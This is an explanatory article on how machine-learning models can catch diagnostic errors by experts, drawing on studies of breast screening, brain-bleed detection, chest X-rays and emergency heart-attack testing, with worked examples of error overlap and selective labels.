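# Using machine learning to find the cases that experts get wrong

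## How a model can be right where an expert is wrong

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns from past cases to predict the answer for a new one. For example, it can learn from a large set of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and a record of which women turned out to have cancer, to score how likely a new mammogram is to show cancer. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, make the same judgement by eye. Both make mistakes, but not always on the same cases. A model can therefore help even if it is no better than the expert on average, as long as there is a way to find the cases that it gets right and the expert gets wrong.

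The usual tool for this is a flag, which the model puts on a case so that the same expert or another will re-examine it. Researchers call it complementarity when an expert and a model together do better than either does alone. There are examples from emergency departments, family doctors and courts, but most of the strong evidence comes from radiology, especially breast screening.

### Breast screening and its measures

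Screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms. The National Health Service (NHS) in England offers women between 50 and 70 a mammogram every three years, according to *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn’t decline over time*, a summary from NIHR, the country's public funder of health research. Two specialists examine each woman's images separately, a practice called double reading, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a group. The trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes readers working through batches of 30 to 50 women at about two women a minute. European guidelines also call for two independent readers (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as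 double reading*, 2012), because two readers find more of the small cancers than one does (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008).

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 1.07 million women in the English screening programme. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of them, and symptoms led to a diagnosis in another 2,046 within three years. Not all of those 2,046 were mistakes by the readers, since a tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time of the screen. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour had appeared. They judged that the original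 readers had plainly missed 17% of the cancers. They could see no sign of another 41% and only faint signs of the rest.

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammograms a reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammograms the reader calls negative. Positive predictive value is the share of the reader's positive calls that turn out to be cancer.

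Positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose that 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, and that a reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The reader catches 8 of the 10 cancers and wrongly recalls 10% of the 990 healthy women, or 99. Only 8 of the 107 recalls are cancers, so the positive predictive value is about 7.5%. If 500 of the 1,000 women had cancer, the same reader would make 400 correct recalls and 50 false ones, and the value would be 89%. The invented figure of 7.5% is not far from real ones for screening, such as the 12.8% in the double-reading programme behind *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*. Low prevalence also makes plain accuracy a poor guide, because when only 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, a reader who called all of them healthy would be right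 99% of the time.

Sensitivity depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) found that US radiologists working unaided caught 87% of cancers diagnosed within a year of screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the first reader caught only 44% in an NHS data set with 39 months of follow-up. The two countries screen differently, but part of the gap exists because the longer follow-up includes cancers that had barely begun to grow when the women were screened.

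A model's sensitivity and specificity also depend on its threshold, the score above which it flags a case. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) pools results for one commercial system that scores mammograms up to 10. At a threshold of 3, 72% of all examinations were false alarms and 0.02% were missed cancers. At a threshold of 9, false alarms fell to 11% and missed cancers rose to 0.12%.

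### Why experts miss things

Radiologists overlook an abnormality more often than they misjudge one. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 60–80% of errors in radiology are failures to see something that was visible in retrospect, and in the rest the radiologist saw the finding but misread its significance. Eye-tracking experiments show that readers can also miss an abnormality they have looked at, because their gaze rests on it too briefly for them to recognize it. In one experiment described in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed.

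Experts miss some breast cancers because the image makes them hard to detect. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) lists dense tissue that hides a tumour, cancers that grow so slowly that they look unchanged from one screen to the next, and regions that readers tend to skip, such as the area behind the nipple. Other misses result from how people search the image.

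Experts sometimes miss things because they stop looking too soon. A radiologist who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another in the same image, an effect called "satisfaction of search". Ending the search early could explain this, but earlier experiments gave that explanation mixed support, and in one study of chest X-rays the total reading time did not change. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by asking people to find faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Eighteen radiologists found the hard-to-see face 68.5% of the time when it was alone, but only 50.0% when an easy one was also there. When they missed the hard face, they gave up after about 21 seconds if they had already found the easy one and after about 32 seconds if they had found nothing. The sample was small and the pictures were not medical, so the study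 supports early stopping as one cause but does not show how much it matters in the clinic.

Experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single sitting, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers. The sitting differed from the clinic in other ways too, since the readers knew that no patient depended on them. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a similar pattern in laboratory searches, where misses rose from 7% to 16% and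 then 30% as targets went from 50% of images to 10% and then 1%. People who rarely find anything seem to want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm, and they may also search for less time.

The effect of fatigue is less clear. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no drop in sensitivity as English screening readers worked through up to 200 women without a 20-minute break. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% to 3.2% over the session, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. These readers chose their own breaks and worked for only an hour or two at a time, so the result may not hold for night shifts. Elsewhere in radiology, *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes trainees on long shifts whose reports contained major discrepancies 2% of the time in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In another study, twelve radiologists read bone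 X-rays less accurately after working overnight.

### Why a model's errors have other causes

A model runs the same calculation on the thousandth image as on the first. It does not get tired or stop searching after a first finding, and a long run of healthy women does not change the score it gives the next one. So it has a fair chance of catching cancers that experts miss through the lapses described above.

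A model's weaknesses come from its training, where it learns whatever features of the images go with the right answer, including features unrelated to the disease. Researchers call these shortcuts, and they can lead to mistakes no radiologist would make. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Because the drain treats that condition, such a model would do well on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and badly on those they had not. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, many chest X-ray models relied on the font of a hospital's text labels, or on whether the patient was lying down.

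Changes of equipment or setting can also disrupt a model while making little difference to a person. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) found that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, NHS researchers had to reset the threshold because the system's scores shifted when they moved it from stored images to live clinics. Unusual anatomy may matter too. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, women whose cancers were caught only by the radiologists were more likely to have had breast-conserving surgery.

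An expert and a model can miss the same cases even when their errors have different causes. Dense tissue can hide a tumour from both, and a model that learns from radiologists' diagnoses may learn to miss what they miss. In a Norwegian data set that Zeng and colleagues include, 113 of the 212 cancers that the model missed were interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed too. Error overlap, the extent to which expert and model are wrong on the same cases, limits how much a model can add.

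### Four kinds of case

In an invented example, an expert and a model each judge 1,000 cases, and every case has two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 800 | 100 |
| **Expert wrong** | 50 | 50 |

Of 1,000 cases, the expert gets 900 right (90%) and the model 850 (85%). But the model is right on 50 of the cases that the expert gets wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 950 right (95%).

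Nobody has that knowledge in advance. But we can see that the expert and the model disagree on 150 cases, and that the expert is right on 100 of them. Following the model on every disagreement would correct 50 errors and add 100 new ones, lowering accuracy to 85%, the model's own score. Suppose instead that we could choose 60 of the disagreements such that the model is right on 40 of them. Following the model on only those 60 would correct 40 errors and add 20, raising accuracy to 92%.

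The gain therefore depends on which cases are chosen. Across all disagreements the model is right one time in three, and following it improves accuracy only in a group of disagreements where it is right more than half the time. When a case is flagged, the expert looks at it again and may reject the flag. An expert who judged all 60 flagged cases correctly on the second look would reach 94% accuracy, and one who dismissed every flag would stay at 90%.

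Comparing the expert's answers with the model's cannot reveal the 50 cases in the last cell, where both are wrong, because when only two answers are possible, two wrong answers must be the same. The table also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, which hardly anyone in screening would accept, so it makes sense to draw up separate tables for women with and without cancer.

### Computer-aided detection

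The idea of using software to catch what radiologists miss is older than today's models. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Few clinics used it until 2002, when the public insurance programme Medicare began paying more for it. By 2008, as Lehman and colleagues recount, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

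*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested the software on the mammograms of 120 women. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per woman. It marked the right place in 16 of 31 cases that had later become interval cancers, but it also marked 82% of the cases without cancer. With its help, 19 radiologists identified 42% of the cancers, up from 32%, and recalled 24% of the cancer-free cases, up from 17%. That could seem a reasonable trade on a test set with a high share of cancers.

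CAD performed worse in ordinary practice. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states adopted it. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers among the women screened with CAD, chance could explain the difference. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. By one estimate from these data, finding one additional cancer required recalling about 157 more women. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller loss of specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in sensitivity.

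Both sets of data included years when clinics were still learning to use CAD and many still used film. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked at 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it, 83.3% against 89.6%. This result comes from a subgroup in an observational study, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about it. One possible reason for the lower sensitivity is that radiologists assumed unmarked spots were safe.

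CAD disappointed in large part because it made so many marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD had raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic view, it would have found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find that one cancer, radiologists would have had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

### Flagging a few cases after the reading

A newer kind of system reduces the marks to a single decision about whether to flag each case. For instance, the system in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives each image a score from 0 to 100 and uses the highest as the score for the whole examination. It flags the examination if that score passes a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the system's specificity matched that of an average screening radiologist.

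The larger change comes from waiting until the expert has decided. CAD marked spots regardless of what the radiologist had decided. A system that has the expert's decision can compare it with its own score and flag only cases where the two disagree, such as when the expert has cleared a woman whose mammogram scores very high. The expert's first judgement also stays independent, because no marks have influenced where they looked. Timing alone would not have fixed CAD's problem, though. In some early studies, radiologists recorded their own reading before they saw the marks, but they still had to go through every mark.

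In the earlier screening example, the reader cleared 893 women, 2 of whom had cancer. A model that flagged one of those two, along with 5% of the healthy women, would send back about 46 cases. CAD, at 2.8 marks per woman, would have made 2,800 marks across all 1,000 women. At the usual pace of two women a minute, a second look at the 46 cases would take less than half an hour. Only one of the 46 would have cancer, a positive predictive value of about 2%. This is lower than the reader's own 7.5% because the reader has already found most of the cancers.

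## Measuring where expert and model errors differ

In that example, the model caught one of the two cancers the reader had cleared. A real model might catch both or neither, and we can't tell which from its average accuracy. To find out, we need to give the expert and the model the same cases, score both, and count how often each is right when the other is wrong. We can then look for the kinds of case on which the model does better, so that a system can flag similar cases in future.

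### A paired-error audit

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe an audit for hospitals that are considering a large language model as a second opinion on diagnoses. Before starting, the hospital decides what will count as the right answer and how many shared errors it will tolerate. Doctors record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs one fixed version of the model on the same information. It scores both sets of answers, sorts each case into one of the four cells described earlier, and breaks the counts down by type of case. Finally, it repeats the audit with doctors who can see the model's answers, since the first round measures only what the model could contribute.

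The expert and the model have to answer separately because each can influence the other. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the language model included every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor and 3% of the time when it answered first.

In a worked example from Amoei and colleagues, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. The doctor alone is wrong on 80, the model alone on 60, and both on 15, so the doctor's error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9.5% × 7.5%, or 0.71%, of cases, which is about seven. The actual count of 15 is 2.1 times as many. Some excess is normal, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of one computer program failed together much more often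 than expected by chance.

They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a tighter limit for cases where a mistake could do serious harm. Few audits could show that a model meets this standard. They calculate that a doctor and model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

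The rule also seems stricter than a flagging system needs. The model in the worked example fails it but is still right on 80 of the doctor's 95 errors. If its errors were independent of the doctor's, it would be right on about 88. The overlap therefore means about eight fewer chances to correct a mistake in 1,000 cases, which makes the model slightly less useful but hardly justifies rejecting it.

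The proposal is still conceptual. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published the four counts for unaided doctors and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. The closest study they cite compared doctors and language models on 2,133 written case descriptions. The best evidence from real patients comes from radiology.

### Brain haemorrhages in Stockholm

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. The on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each scan first, and a fully qualified radiologist had read it again within a few days. Both radiologists and all three algorithms called 3,517 of the scans clear. Specialists reviewed the other 385 and confirmed bleeding in 176.

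The first reader missed 24 of the 176 bleeds. The second reader caught 16 of these, and at least one algorithm flagged the eight that both readers missed. Järlevi and colleagues write that the algorithms flagged all 24, although their counts for the three products, 3, 3 and 17, add up to only 23. The bleeds that the readers missed were mostly small, shallow ones between the skull and the upper surface of the brain.

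These counts show why an algorithm's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many of a reader's misses it will catch. One of the two weaker algorithms caught 64% of all bleeds, so a hospital might have expected it to catch about 15 of the first reader's 24 misses, but it caught only three. Even the best product, Aidoc, caught 90% of all bleeds but only 17 of the 24 misses (71%), because some bleeds are hard for both the reader and the algorithm.

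The separate and combined scores of Aidoc and the first reader show how much their errors overlapped. Both caught 142 bleeds, only the reader caught 10, only Aidoc caught 17, and both missed 7. If their errors were independent, they would have missed only about two of the same bleeds. The true number of shared misses may be higher than 7, because nobody re-examined the scans that all five had called clear.

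Limiting this comparison to patients with bleeds changes the result. Across all 3,902 scans, chance would produce less than one shared error, so the same seven misses would be more than ten times the expected number. Much of that excess would arise because both the reader and Aidoc make more mistakes on bleeds than on clear scans. Amoei and colleagues' worked example pools all cases, so a hospital that copied it could overestimate the overlap.

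Aidoc also raised 39 false alarms. If a hospital had sent back every scan that Aidoc called positive and the first reader called clear, it would have sent back at most 56, including the 17 bleeds. The positive predictive value would have been at least 30%, far better than the 2% in the screening example. Järlevi and colleagues calculate that adding Aidoc would raise the first reader's sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0% without lowering specificity. But that assumes the radiologist accepts every correct flag and rejects every false one. They describe the result as an upper bound and plan to study how radiologists respond in practice.

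### Which breast cancers each side misses

Dutch researchers made a similar comparison on 42,236 screening mammograms, using a commercial system called Transpara, and followed the women for four years. *AI as an independent second reader*, a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, reports 580 cancers in total. Screening found 291 of them, 102 were interval cancers, and 187 were found later.

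*Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports that one radiologist caught 46.9% of the 580 cancers and Transpara caught 48.6%. Two radiologists caught 51.7%, while one radiologist and Transpara together caught 60.2%. The figures are low because of the long follow-up. Transpara alone was barely better than one radiologist, but it added much more than a second radiologist did because its errors differed more from the first radiologist's.

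Double reading led to 1,244 recalls, and one radiologist with Transpara would have led to 2,112. That is 868 more recalls for about 49 more cancers, or about 18 for each extra cancer. The researchers conclude that such a scheme would need an effective arbitration step. They also count a recall as correct if the woman had cancer at any time in the follow-up, even though further tests at the time of the screen might have found nothing.

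The same arithmetic as before gives the overlap in both studies:

| | Both caught | Only the reader caught | Only the model caught | Both missed | Both missed, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **176 bleeds, first reader and Aidoc** | 142 | 10 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| **580 breast cancers, one reader and Transpara** | 205 | 67 | 77 | 231 | 158 |

Many of the 231 cancers that both missed were probably invisible at the time of the screen.

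An AI system and a radiologist can catch the same number of cancers but miss different ones. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, set Transpara's threshold so that it caught as many cancers as the first reader, 1,301 out of 2,041. Transpara caught 139 interval cancers to the reader's 39, but 1,162 screen-detected cancers to the reader's 1,262. Part of this difference is due to how the groups are defined, since the radiologists' screening had by definition caught the screen-detected cancers and not the interval cancers.

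The additional cancers that Transpara flagged were often serious. Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* that Transpara flagged 61 of the interval and later cancers in the Dutch study. By the time of diagnosis, 57 of these (93%) were invasive (had spread into surrounding tissue), compared with 67% of screen-detected cancers. The later cancers had more time to grow, though, so they may not have been invasive when Transpara flagged them.

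*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined what the missed cancers look like. It used 26 cancers on which a different system and human readers had disagreed, 15 missed by the system and 11 by the readers. Fourteen radiologists examined the images. The cancers that the system had missed were smaller, with a median of 9 mm against 21 mm, and harder to see. The radiologists saw no lesion in 29% of their readings of these cancers, compared with 16% for the cancers that readers had missed. Suspicious calcifications (small deposits of calcium) were about twice as common in the cancers that readers had missed, but that difference could be chance.

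Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people tend to overlook visible cancers, while the system tends to score small, faint ones just below its threshold. This would fit what eye-tracking shows about radiologists. But the evidence is thin, because ten of the readers' 11 misses came from one hospital, and a cancer could count as missed by readers even if only one of several readers had cleared it.

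*Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* found that the cancers detected by AI and by human readers were alike in size, grade and invasiveness. But it compared all the cancers that each had detected, including many that both had detected, and this overlap would hide any differences among the rest.

### Testing whether experts add information

Even when a model does better than an expert, following the model wherever they disagree can be a mistake if the expert knows things that the model does not. An emergency doctor, for example, can talk to the patient, while a risk score uses only the recorded data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether experts are using such information.

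A doctor sees two patients with identical records, admits one and sends the other home. Only the first turns out to need hospital care. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the records, the opposite choice was just as likely. One pair proves little, since the doctor could have been lucky. But over many pairs, a doctor with no extra information should do no better than tossing a coin to decide which patient in each pair to admit.

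The test, called ExpertTest, works in this way:

1. It pairs up patients whose records are as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, it swaps the doctor's two decisions with a probability of one half, and then counts the errors across all pairs.
3. It repeats the second step many times, and calculates how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If that happens only 1% of the time, the doctor was probably drawing on something outside the records. The test's null hypothesis is that the expert's judgement and the outcome are independent given the recorded data.

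Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score based on nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors who decided whether to admit these patients, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information the score lacked. The result is less certain when the paired patients are only roughly alike, because the doctor may be responding to a recorded difference between them. The test also does not show which patients the doctors know more about.

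### Cases that models cannot tell apart

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) developed a way to find those patients by sorting cases into groups whose members look the same to every model in a chosen set. Within such a group, the covariance between any model's predictions and the true outcomes is close to zero (at most some small number α), so the models' scores are almost no help in telling who is ill. If the expert's judgements do track the outcomes within the group, the expert is adding information that the models lack. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple formula based on the expert's judgement will then have a lower average squared error than any of the models, by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgement and outcome, minus 2α. Since the groups depend only on the models' inputs, a system can assign a new patient to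 one before any expert has looked at the case.

Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models and three radiologists to detect a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6%), all eight models predicted a collapsed lung, and the models could not tell which of these patients had one. The radiologists could, to some extent. One correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients in this group without a collapsed lung and identified 84.0% of those with one. By the correlation measure used in the study, all three radiologists beat every model on this group.

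The radiologists did not necessarily make fewer mistakes than the models. The percentages are based on 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. The radiologist described above correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without a collapsed lung but missed 17 of the 106 with one, and so got 107 of the 148 right. The models called everyone positive and got 106 right.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) raises this objection in general form. An expert's opinion can improve a prediction without changing what anyone should do, in which case it has no practical value. In the group of 148, 72% of patients had a collapsed lung. The figure was 79% when the radiologist said there was one and 49% when the radiologist said there wasn't. If a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the probability is above one in six.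 Both figures are above that, so the radiologist's opinion never changes the decision. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is five in six, and the opinion again changes nothing because both figures are below it.

Shah and colleagues found the same thing on X-rays from the same collection, with five radiologists and five conditions. When missed conditions and false alarms were equally bad, a radiologist's opinion tended to improve the decision more in cases where it added more information. This link disappeared when one kind of error was five times as bad as the other. When false alarms were the worse error, they estimated that the radiologist's opinion could not change the right decision in 97% of the cases in the top tenth for disagreement between the model and the radiologist.

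An audit should therefore record the consequences of each error as well as who made it. Flagging also requires caution with groups like the 148 patients. All eight models agreed on every one of these patients but were wrong about 42 of them, so their agreement is weak evidence that a radiologist was wrong to call such a patient healthy.

### Comparing a model with individual doctors

A model may do better than some experts and worse than others. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied free health checks for couples in China who were planning a pregnancy. Doctors had judged whether each pregnancy would be risky, and the records showed whether the birth was normal. The study covered 584 doctors with more than 300 cases each.

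Changing a model's threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, so its possible results form a curve. Each doctor is a point on the same graph. If the point lies below the curve, then at some threshold the model would have fewer misses and fewer false alarms than that doctor.

Averaging doctors' results can make them look worse than they are. If a cautious doctor and a relaxed one both fall exactly on the model's curve, their average falls below it because the curve bends. The model then seems to beat doctors who are each as good as it is.

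Comparing the model with doctors one by one raises a different problem, because luck strongly affects each doctor's results. The typical doctor had about 400 cases in the data that Feng and colleagues used for the comparison, and roughly 5% of births were abnormal, so a typical doctor's sensitivity rested on about 20 births. Feng and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty in two ways. In the stricter method, they drew a region of plausible values around each doctor's result and counted the model as better only if a single threshold beat every point in the region. By this standard, the model was better than 175 doctors (30.0%). The other method required a 95% probability that some single threshold beat the doctor, and by that standard the model was better than 269 doctors (46.1%).

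These numbers depend on whether the doctor or the model must be shown to be better. When Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the model should replace every doctor who could not be shown to be better than it, only six or seven doctors remained. For about half of the 584 doctors, the data could not show which was better. The method was also more likely to select doctors with many patients, largely because there was more evidence about them.

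Replacing the 269 doctors' decisions with the model's raised overall sensitivity from 22.6% to 33.2% and cut the false alarm rate from 20.7% to 18.6%. Feng and colleagues also tried predicting which patients each doctor would get wrong and replacing only those decisions, which is closer to flagging. This did no better than replacing all of a doctor's decisions. A weakness of both results is that a doctor's correct warning would count as a false alarm if it led to treatment that prevented the bad outcome.

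### Checking the result on new cases

Any search for the kinds of case where a model does better than an expert can turn up differences that are due to chance. Suppose that an expert and a model disagree on 500 cases, and that each is right half the time in every kind of case. If an analyst splits these cases into 20 groups of 25, say by age and type of scan, the model will typically be right about 17 times out of 25, or 68%, in its best group. If a system then flagged new patients' cases of that kind, the model would be right in only half of the disagreements.

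The remedy is to choose the group on one set of cases and measure the result on another. Feng and colleagues set aside 30% of each doctor's cases, used the other 70% to train the model and decide which doctors it should replace, and measured the gains above only on the cases they had set aside. Otherwise, doctors who had merely had a run of bad luck would have made the model look better than it was. Aidoc's 17 out of 24 in the Stockholm study may be slightly too high, because it was the best of three results on the same scans and the study had no second sample to check it on. But the gap between 17 and 3 is too wide to be luck alone. Alur and colleagues warn that their margins of error for the models are not strictly valid, because they used the models' predictions to select the 148 patients.

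The second sample also has to be large enough. In the earlier invented example, the model was right on 40 of 60 selected disagreements. If a fresh sample gave the same result, the model's true rate could be from about 54% to 77%. At the lower end, following the model would hardly help.

Cases set aside at random come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the rest, so testing on them cannot detect a change like the shift in scores that NHS researchers saw in live clinics. A hospital can check for such a change by fixing the group and the threshold in advance, then running the model on its next few thousand patients before showing anyone its flags.

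## Establishing who was right

An audit can only count errors if someone knows the right answer for each case. A disagreement between a model and an expert does not show which of them is wrong. A model may rate a patient as high-risk because of a pattern in the records that the doctor overlooked, or because the records do not show that the patient looks well. To decide, researchers need a reference standard, the evidence they treat as the truth when they score both sides. In breast screening, some of that evidence comes from interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. In much of medicine, the evidence is missing for the disputed cases because the expert decided who got tested.

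### Selective labels

Researchers know the outcome only for the cases that the expert chose to test or treat, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a model scores 200 emergency patients as high risk for a heart attack. Doctors test 100 of them and find 30 heart attacks. They send the other 100 home, and nobody records that 10 of these patients are also having heart attacks.

An analyst who counts the untested patients as healthy will conclude that the doctors missed nobody and that the model raised 100 false alarms, because this method treats every decision not to test as correct. An analyst who assumes that the untested patients are like the tested ones will conclude that the doctors missed 30 heart attacks, three times the true number. This second method favours the model because it ignores any good reasons the doctors had for sending people home.

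Counting untested patients as healthy also affects what a model learns. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, do this by definition. Imagine two groups of 100 patients, each with 20 people who have a disease. If doctors test a random 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, the records will show about 16 cases in the first and 8 in the second. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn that the second has half the risk. It will then flag fewer patients in the second group, and doctors who follow the flags will keep testing too few of them.

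Researchers accept the assumption that untested patients are negative because training only on tested patients may produce a model that works only for the small fraction whom doctors would have tested anyway. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes replacing the assumed negatives with estimated labels, but an estimate from the records cannot recover what a doctor saw and did not write down.

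### Heart attacks in the emergency department

Mullainathan and Obermeyer designed the study in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019) to address this difficulty. They used records of 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large, highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. They excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as advanced cancer or dementia, because these patients would have less to gain from invasive treatment.

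Mullainathan and Obermeyer define a heart attack as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. No test in the emergency department can confirm one. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. If the cardiologist finds a blockage, they usually open it with a small tube called a stent. Some patients have a cheaper stress test first. Doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then had a stent or open-heart surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer took either treatment as a sign that the test had found a blockage.

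Their model used 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of each visit, including the patient's age, two years of diagnoses and laboratory results, and the main symptom the triage nurse recorded. The researchers trained it on three-quarters of the patients to predict which tests would find a blockage, and checked it on the remaining quarter. They used its predictions only to pick out groups of patients about whom doctors might be wrong, and then looked at what had happened to those patients to judge who was right.

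The table divides the tested patients in the remaining quarter into fifths by predicted risk. The last column gives the testing rate among all visits in the same range of risk.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per year of life gained | Visits that led to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
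| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Over-testing is the easier error to show, since every tested patient has a result. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which looks acceptable by the usual American standards, but that average combines tests that were very good value with tests that were very poor value. If a year of life is worth $150,000, doctors could have skipped 62% of the tests.

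Under-testing is harder to establish because doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest range of risk, and nobody knows what tests on the others would have found. Taken at face value, the model's predictions imply 2,738 blockages among the high-risk untested patients, compared with the 266 that testing found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible, and they could partly explain the error. Some patients had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the doctors saw but the model's data did not include. When the researchers added these recordings to a new model, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

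The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and blockages or heart damage that doctors diagnosed later and a blood test confirmed. If the doctors had good reasons to think that a patient's heart was fine, such events should be rare. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when the risk of an event is above 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so doctors were right not to test most of them. Among the 0.9% with the highest predicted risk, the rate was 8.3%. This group covers at most about 540 visits, but a rate so far above 2% is unlikely to be due to chance. The true rate may be even higher, because apart from deaths, the researchers could count only events that brought patients back to the same hospital system.

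### What the doctors might have known

These events answer the objection that doctors could see signs of low risk that were missing from the data. But doctors may still have recognized the danger and thought the patient too frail for a stent. Mullainathan and Obermeyer address this by looking at two cheap tests, the ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Doctors order these for anyone with a suspected heart problem, including people who could not have invasive treatment.

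In the highest-risk quarter, 7.5% of all untested patients had an adverse event. The rate was 4.3% among the 19% of the quarter's patients who had neither an ECG nor a test for blockage, and 6.6% among the 41% who had neither a troponin result nor a test for blockage. So doctors seemed to know something about who was unsuitable for treatment, but this cannot explain most of the missed risk. Many of these patients apparently raised no suspicion of heart trouble.

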